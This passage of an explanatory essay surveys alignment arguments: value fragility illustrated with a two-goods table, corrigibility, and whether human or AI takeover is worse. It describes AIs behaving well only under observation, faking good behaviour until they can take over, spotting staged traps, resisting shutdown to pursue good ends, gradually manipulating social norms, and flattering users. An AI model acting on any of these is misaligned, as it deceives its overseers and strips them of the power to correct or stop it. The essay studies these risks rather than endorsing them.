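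Karnofsky compares it to the Volkswagen scandal. In 2015 American regulators found that the company had programmed its diesel engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that the regulators caught this because independent testers could measure emissions on real roads, and because engineers could understand the device responsible. Nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to overpower humanity, and researchers still understand only part of what goes on inside a model.

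An AI could turn on people after gaining power even if it had never deceived them. Lear's daughters were lying when they professed their love, but a young idealist who becomes a tyrant may have meant every word. Reading the AI's mind could expose a plan to betray people later, but an AI that had never thought about betrayal would have no such plan to find.

Developers could sensibly hand over power gradually and watch for trouble, which would catch an AI whose behavior gets steadily worse. But an agent with an aversion of 3 behaves perfectly until the chance of getting caught drops below 7 percent, so overseers who stopped at 8 percent would see no misbehavior. They could stage a situation in which the AI seems to have escaped all oversight, but a clever AI might suspect a trap and act as if it were more likely to be caught.

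Human societies have never learned to test rulers in advance either. They have mostly relied on limited terms, rival branches of government and the ability to remove a leader who turns out badly. These safeguards work only while the ruler is weak enough for others to enforce them.

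## Would a good person still be good as a superintelligence?

Engineers who had emulated the kind physicist could then enhance the copy. They might run her faster, enlarge her memory and improve her reasoning until she was far more intelligent than anyone alive. Power might corrupt her along the way, but if it didn't, and she meant as well as she ever had, would her actions still lead to good results?

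Bostrom uses "predictability through inheritance" to mean forecasting a superintelligence's motives from those of the person it copies. He warns that enhancement could corrupt those motives, and even small risks would add up. If each upgrade had a 1 percent chance of destroying the physicist's concern for others, that concern would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 upgrades.

A good person would have a reason to be careful about upgrading her mind. Bostrom argues that almost any agent wants to keep its present final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. A woman who wants strangers to do well would turn down an upgrade that would probably make her indifferent to them. But she can only do this if she knows beforehand what the upgrade will do. If one upgrade makes her slightly colder without her noticing, she will decide about the next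 one as a colder person.

Bostrom also describes agents that would change their final goals on purpose. One might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify this, so that they would trust it in a deal. Another might delete a goal that takes more resources to store than it is ever likely to be worth. A third might want to become more compassionate. Humans also tend to let their goals drift, so the physicist might guard her kindness less carefully than a sand-counting AI would guard its interest in sand.

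### Old values in new situations

Even if every upgrade worked perfectly, she would face choices no human has faced. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks this alone could make her unsafe. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on. Dai suspects that human values fail in the same way, and he calls this and similar weaknesses "human safety problems". He concludes that designers shouldn't start by assuming that humans are safe, and suggests that an AI built from scratch might be safer than a person.

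One of his examples is a computer game in which creatures that seem to be sentient have accidentally evolved. Is it all right to shut the game down? Does it help to save it first, if nobody plans to resume it? What if an identical copy, with identical creatures, is running somewhere else? Leaving the game on could also be wrong, because the computer might do much more good running something else. The physicist's kindness would make her care about the creatures, but it wouldn't be enough for her to work out whether two identical ones matter twice as much as one. A superintelligence that ran billions of simulations could face questions like this every day.

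A critic replied that instincts keep people safe and that reasoning is the dangerous part. Someone whose grand theory of society implies that he should kill a whole class of people should trust his gut feelings instead. Dai answered that nobody should trust gut feelings far outside the situations that shaped them, but he came to think that instinct and reasoning should check each other. That seems right for people as they are, but enhancement could easily upset the balance. It might give the physicist a thousand times as many clever arguments without changing her instincts.

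Dai proposes keeping the people whose judgment matters away from strange situations. He imagines emulated humans living in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual world, with other people for company and no powerful agent trying to manipulate them. An AI's final goal would be to do what these idealized people would want after long reflection. Because emulating them might take far too much computing power, the AI would start by treating actual people's opinions as evidence of what the idealized people would conclude. If the actual people later became corrupted, the AI might by then be capable enough to work out what the idealized people would want without relying on them.

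Like Armstrong's pairing of a human-level mind with an Oracle, this proposal gets superhuman ability without making any human superhuman. One objection is that people in a peaceful virtual village may be worse judges of a crisis than the people living through it. Defenders reply that the villagers could choose any experience they thought they needed. But every such experience would take them further from the familiar setting that keeps their judgment sound. The villagers might also work out that they are probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result, or use their influence to benefit themselves rather than the people outside.

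### How a small error can ruin everything

Value fragility is the claim that slightly wrong values, pursued with great power, lead to a nearly worthless outcome. Yudkowsky's best-known example is a mind with every human value except the dislike of boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

A calculation with two goods shows how this could happen. Suppose friendship and discovery are each worthless without the other, and the true value of an outcome is the smaller of x, the amount of friendship, and y, the amount of discovery. Each unit of either takes one unit of resources. An agent that is nearly right about how much each good matters, but treats them as substitutes, tries to maximize x + 0.9y instead.

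| What the agent maximizes | Budget | Limit on each good | What it buys | True value | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0.9y | 10 | 5 | 5 of x, 5 of y | 5 | 5 |
| x + 0.9y | 10 | none | 10 of x, 0 of y | 0 | 5 |
| x + 0.9y | 1,000 | none | 1,000 of x, 0 of y | 0 | 500 |
| log x + 0.9 log y | 1,000 | none | 526 of x, 474 of y | 474 | 500 |

While the limits hold, the agent buys all the x it can get, spends the rest on y, and does as well as anyone could. Someone who only saw it under those conditions would think its values were perfect. Without the limits, it buys no y, because another unit of x always looks slightly better. Making the agent richer doesn't help, since the true value is 0 at any budget.

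The last row has the same 10 percent error in the weights, but each extra unit of a good is worth less to the agent than the one before. The agent divides its money in the ratio 1 to 0.9 and loses only about 5 percent of what was possible. So the damage depends on the form of an agent's values as well as on how far off the weights are.

The enhanced physicist's row depends on whether what she wants levels off. Most of what people want does, as it seems to have done for Chuck Feeney when he gave away his fortune, and that would put her in the last row. But some people's moral principles don't level off. Someone who believes that twice as much happiness is always twice as good might behave sensibly as a human because she lacks the means to do anything else, and then, as a superintelligence, turn the galaxy into whatever produces the most happiness per ton.

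### Are people dangerous to one another?

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores the idea that if small differences in values are so dangerous, people should fear each other as well as AI. Yudkowsky would see it as a catastrophe if everyone had wonderful experiences inside machines, cut off from reality, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with that future. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday matters with negative utilitarians, who only want to prevent suffering. But if they controlled the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city but end up on opposite sides of the region.

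Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that nobody should trust anyone else with the future, or even trust herself next year, because by then reading a book or falling in love may have shifted her values a little. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky does either. He thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer would. But anyone who agrees with him, and still thinks fragility means AI will turn out badly, needs to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to people.

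One possible explanation is that all humans would reach much the same values if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. A better explanation is that humans are far more like one another than like any AI. That makes the physicist a safer choice than an AI with alien values, but it leaves open how similar values have to be to be safe. In the table, a 10 percent difference was fatal in one case and almost harmless in another.

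Carlsmith thinks much of the danger comes from imagining that a single human or machine rules alone. People have never shared one set of values, and they live together partly because nobody is strong enough to impose their values on everyone else.

The two-goods example gives this some support. If a second agent makes the opposite mistake and maximizes 0.9x + y, and each agent spends 500, one buys 500 of x and the other buys 500 of y. The true value is then 500, the best possible, whereas either agent alone would have produced 0. But if both agents overrate x, they both buy x and the value is 0 again. Sharing power among several agents therefore helps only if they make different mistakes, and a thousand copies of the same physicist would all make the same ones. Carlsmith also points out that people would gain little from a balance of power between an AI that wanted staples and one that wanted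 thumbtacks, so at least one of the powerful agents has to care about people.

A reader of the essay thought that the case against sharing the world with beings of different values would apply equally to children. Every child dilutes everyone else's power and will grow up to want different things, yet few people would be better off if the Earth had 800 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion. The reader accepted that the argument would not cover AIs that were warlike or that banded together against humans. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks that different values are a threat in themselves, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence. People benefit from a larger population by trading and working with others, and a superintelligence might not need anything that people could offer.

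### An AI that accepts correction

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith looks for a way to be safe without getting an AI's values exactly right. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that current training methods will give AIs a tangle of alien drives, that the world such an AI would like best is worthless to humans, and that a superintelligence could bring that world about. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the drives will be alien, and he accepts for the sake of argument that value is fragile. But he thinks people could survive even if both are true, because they don't need to build an AI whose favorite world is a good one.

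Carlsmith uses two of Yudkowsky's terms. A sovereign AI has such good values that people could trust it to steer the future without ever correcting it. A corrigible AI has imperfect values, but it follows instructions and lets people correct it or shut it down. Carlsmith notes that even a perfect sovereign would take over the world, though it would then rule well. An enhanced physicist who acted on her own judgment would also be a sovereign. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith said that making anyone an all-powerful dictator, human or not, is a "dicey game".

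The corrigible AI he has in mind judges actions as well as outcomes. An agent that wants to minimize the number of lies may tell one lie to prevent five, whereas an agent that refuses to lie considers only whether its next statement is a lie, and stays honest even if this will lead it to tell five lies later. Similarly, a corrigible AI should obey an instruction to shut down, even though it will then never follow another instruction. It could still work hard on a ten-year project, but only because someone had asked it to.

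Carlsmith expects that kind of motivation to survive small errors much better than a desire for some ideal future would. He compares recognizing cats in photographs with producing the most catlike image possible. A program with a slightly odd idea of a cat can still recognize cats well, but if it tried to produce the most catlike image, it would exaggerate everything odd about its idea. An AI might likewise be motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that differs from honesty in some cases. This would not be a disaster if schmonesty and honesty required the same behavior whenever the AI had a chance to seize power.

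The two-goods agent illustrates the same difference. Its owner could limit how much of each good it may buy instead of correcting its objective. With a budget of 10, the ideal limit is 5. If the owner mistakenly sets it at 6, the agent buys 6 of x and 4 of y, and the true value is 4 instead of 5. If he sets it at 7, the value is 3. The result gets worse gradually as the error in the limit grows, whereas an equally small error in what the agent maximizes eliminated all of the value.

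In the example the agent obeys the limit, but Carlsmith concedes that real AIs might not. An AI that refuses to lie, but still badly wants something that power would get it, may find a way to take over without lying. An AI whose aversion to lying is too weak will override it when enough is at stake, while one whose aversion is absolute may become so obsessed with the tiniest risk of saying something false that it is useless. An AI may also fake good behavior until it has a chance to take over, and very intelligent minds may strongly tend not to take orders.

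Carlsmith places his hopes mainly in AIs of intermediate ability, which people could still restrict and supervise, and which could help make their successors safe. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on something to turn down power when it is smarter than humans and nobody understands its motives. He thinks people should try very hard to avoid having to do so.

One of Carlsmith's readers doubted that an AI would ever internalize such prohibitions. When they work in humans, they work because people care about what kind of person they are. Developers mostly train AIs to get results, so an AI might treat a rule against lying as one more obstacle. Carlsmith could answer that today's AIs already follow instructions fairly well in situations they weren't trained for, but those AIs have seldom been able to gain much by disobeying.

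The physicist would probably not be very corrigible as an AI, perhaps partly because she is kind. If she believed she could save millions of lives, she would have a strong reason to stop anyone from switching her off. Humans generally resist being killed or brainwashed, but most of them aren't trying to rule the world, which suggests to Carlsmith that an AI could be safe without being completely obedient. He is drawn to the idea of an AI that acts as a conscientious objector, refusing to take part in something abhorrent but not trying to stop people from retraining it or shutting it down. A nurse behaves this way when she refuses to assist at an execution but doesn't sabotage the prison.

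### Do good ends crowd out good character?

Byrnes likes corrigibility less than Carlsmith does. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he worries that even an AI that prided itself on being helpful would flatter people, because few people find it helpful when someone keeps pressing a disagreement. That is one reason he prefers his "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd".

Byrnes's AI would have virtues such as honesty, but it would also want certain outcomes, such as people being happy. He worries that over time the desire for outcomes will override the virtues. For example, an AI might want everyone to be as blissful as possible and also take pride in respecting social norms. It would never force anyone onto a heroin drip, but it might shift the norms a little each year until people asked for one.

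Society could be rated on a scale from 0, where it is today, to 100, where everyone is on a drip. If the AI considers it wrong to move society by more than 1 point a year, it can move society to 100 in a century without doing anything it considers wrong. An AI that looked at the whole century would see where society was heading and could refuse to take the first step.

Byrnes presents the disagreement as another argument between his pessimist and his optimist. The optimist asks why the AI's virtuous side should be the short-sighted one. An AI that cares about respecting people should notice if it is gradually manipulating them, and object. The pessimist replies that human culture has drifted a long way with hardly anyone planning it. The optimist thinks that happened because nobody was in charge, and that a single superintelligence could plan ahead. It might think of its life as a story,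 and want both to be honest today and to have led people somewhere good. The pessimist points out that these aims will sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees which will prevail.

The optimist also asks why the same pessimism wouldn't apply to humans, who don't generally put one another into pleasure machines. The pessimist suspects that in the long run they will. Byrnes concludes that the problem isn't hopeless in principle, but an AI could easily get the balance wrong. The optimist's best point is that foresight can serve the virtues as well as the desire for bliss. That would favor the physicist if enhancement made her better at noticing manipulation as well as at carrying it out.

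Byrnes is torn over whether her makers should then fix some of her values permanently. If they lock in nothing, not even the belief that torture is bad, nobody can predict what she will want after rethinking everything she knows. If they do lock in a value, they rule out moral progress, and that value may stop making sense once her understanding of the world changes. He leans toward not locking values in, which is how humans have always lived, and would trust the AI to look after the values it cares about most. His reason is close to Bostrom's and has the same weakness, since a slowly changing mind may not notice the values it is losing.

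### Asking no more of machines than of people

In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, thinks that this kind of drift comes with being intelligent. He starts from the only general intelligence anyone has seen, that of humans and other animals. In his view, a useful agent has to be independent, creative and always learning, and these qualities also allow it to deceive and disobey. Any "factory settings" for good behavior may fade as it learns, or it may choose to remove them. So he proposes holding AI to the more modest standard people apply to well-behaved humans and trained animals, which is that its behavior should be acceptable almost always to almost everyone it affects.

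Minai would teach values in stages, as parents do, so that the AI learned right from wrong before it could do much harm. He thinks current methods train a model on everything first and try to civilize it afterward, which he compares to taming an adult raised by wolves. If he is right, the physicist has an advantage over other AIs, because she learned to control her temper long before she learned physics. But Minai doesn't think a good upbringing guarantees good behavior, since even deeply rooted values can fail under stress or bad influence.

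"Almost always" is also a much lower standard for a superintelligence than for a person. Someone who makes 50 decisions a day that affect others, and gets one in 10,000 of them badly wrong, does so about once every 200 days. An equally reliable AI that made 50 million such decisions a day would get 5,000 badly wrong. If one of those mistakes were irreversible, the AI's good average wouldn't matter. Minai admits his standard offers little protection against anything far more intelligent than humans. He says people might be no more able to shape its attitudes than chimpanzees are to shape ours.

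### If people served ants

A superintelligence might be devoted to people and still serve them badly, because it could do things they have no words for. Nobody can give a direct example of something humans can't imagine, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer writes short fictional memoirs of humans whose purpose is to do what ants want.

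In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They take great satisfaction in this work and never learn any science. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans don't think to do anything about it. The humans in the second memoir have more freedom. They enjoy killing anteaters so much that they build huge anteater farms, then release the animals beside the colonies for the pleasure of spearing them just in time, though they are sometimes too slow. The ants couldn't have forbidden the farms in advance or understood them afterward.

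Other memoirs describe safer arrangements, which fail when a fungus arrives. Humans who may only give the ants information can't explain infection to them. Humans who may act only in ways an ant would recognize can lead a sick ant away from the nest but can't use an antifungal drug. Later, the humans protect the ants and their anthills exactly as they are, and fill the galaxy with laboratories to keep one species on one planet safe. In the last memoir, a council debates what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some ants off at nearly the speed of light.

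The council means well, and it may be the closest of these arrangements to what the physicist would do. But an ant that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant, so there may be no fact about what it would want. If the council gives up and maximizes the ants' pleasure, it is following its own idea of what is good for them. Soares raised a similar doubt about humans and a young alien species. Wanting what is good for others doesn't settle whose idea of their good to follow.

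Conitzer thinks the answer may depend on whether there are objective moral facts for a superintelligence to discover and act on. But people might not like what it found. He asks whether they would accept letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a certain kind of lizard if that turned out to be the right thing to do.

The comparison with ants may exaggerate the distance. Perhaps people could follow a superintelligence's reasoning with enough time and help, in which case it could ask them what they wanted. Conitzer doubts this, and mentions that after a century of quantum theory, people still have little intuitive grasp of it. The physicist would have one advantage over Conitzer's council because she used to be human, while nobody on the council had ever been an ant. But adults used to be three years old, and that doesn't tell them what a three-year-old would want done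 about a mortgage, so they decide for the child, usually with love but without giving the child a say.

### Would a human ruler be better than an AI?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that many people may be wrong to prefer having a human in charge rather than a machine. He thinks the AIs of the time were more patient, honest and unselfish than most people because of how they were trained. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still does, whereas developers try to reward AIs only for behaving well. Developers can also watch an AI far more closely than anyone can watch a child.

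The comparison should, however, be between the AIs and humans that would seize control of the world, not between the average AI and the average human, because the average human would not seize control. Davidson makes this comparison. AIs could do worse in it even if they are better on average, because nobody knows much about what future AIs will value, and their values may vary more widely than those of humans. Suppose AIs average 70 on some scale of goodness, with a standard deviation of 30, while humans average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and anyone below 30 would seize power. If both follow a bell curve, about 9 percent of the AIs and 2 percent of the humans would seize power. Those AIs would average about 16 on the scale, compared with about 26 for those humans.

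Davidson doesn't think a single scale is quite right. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on their respect for the law and for other people's freedom, and less on what they want in the long run. An AI that took over would have failed to learn that respect, but it might still have learned to want a good future. A human who took over seems more likely than an AI to be self-obsessed, and perhaps vengeful or sadistic. The AI would also make fewer disastrous blunders, although a human ruler could ask an AI for advice. Overall, Davidson leans toward thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

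Davidson's argument relies on AIs continuing to learn their character mainly from training that rewards kindness and honesty. He acknowledges that future AIs may spend far more of their training on automated tasks, which reward finishing the job and avoiding anything unnecessary, and those habits would be much less reassuring in a ruler. When the essay appeared on LessWrong under the title *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader raised this as his main objection. He thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, and that more training on such tasks would make it hard. Another reader pointed out that AIs in experiments have often learned goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended.

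Davidson's point about people who grab power doesn't apply to the physicist, because she wouldn't have schemed to get her power. But she would still have all the other problems of a sovereign, and the engineers who enhanced her would have to be right about her the first time.

The readers disagreed most about extinction. Several thought an AI was much more likely than a human to kill everyone, and that even a terrible human dictator would leave some chance of a better future. Someone replied that we can't settle this from history, because Hitler spared the people around him but also needed them. Another reader answered that most of what people want, beyond food and safety, involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared, so a dictator would keep some people alive. The reply was that AIs may one day be funnier, kinder and more attractive than any human, and a ruler who kept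 people only for their company might then replace them.
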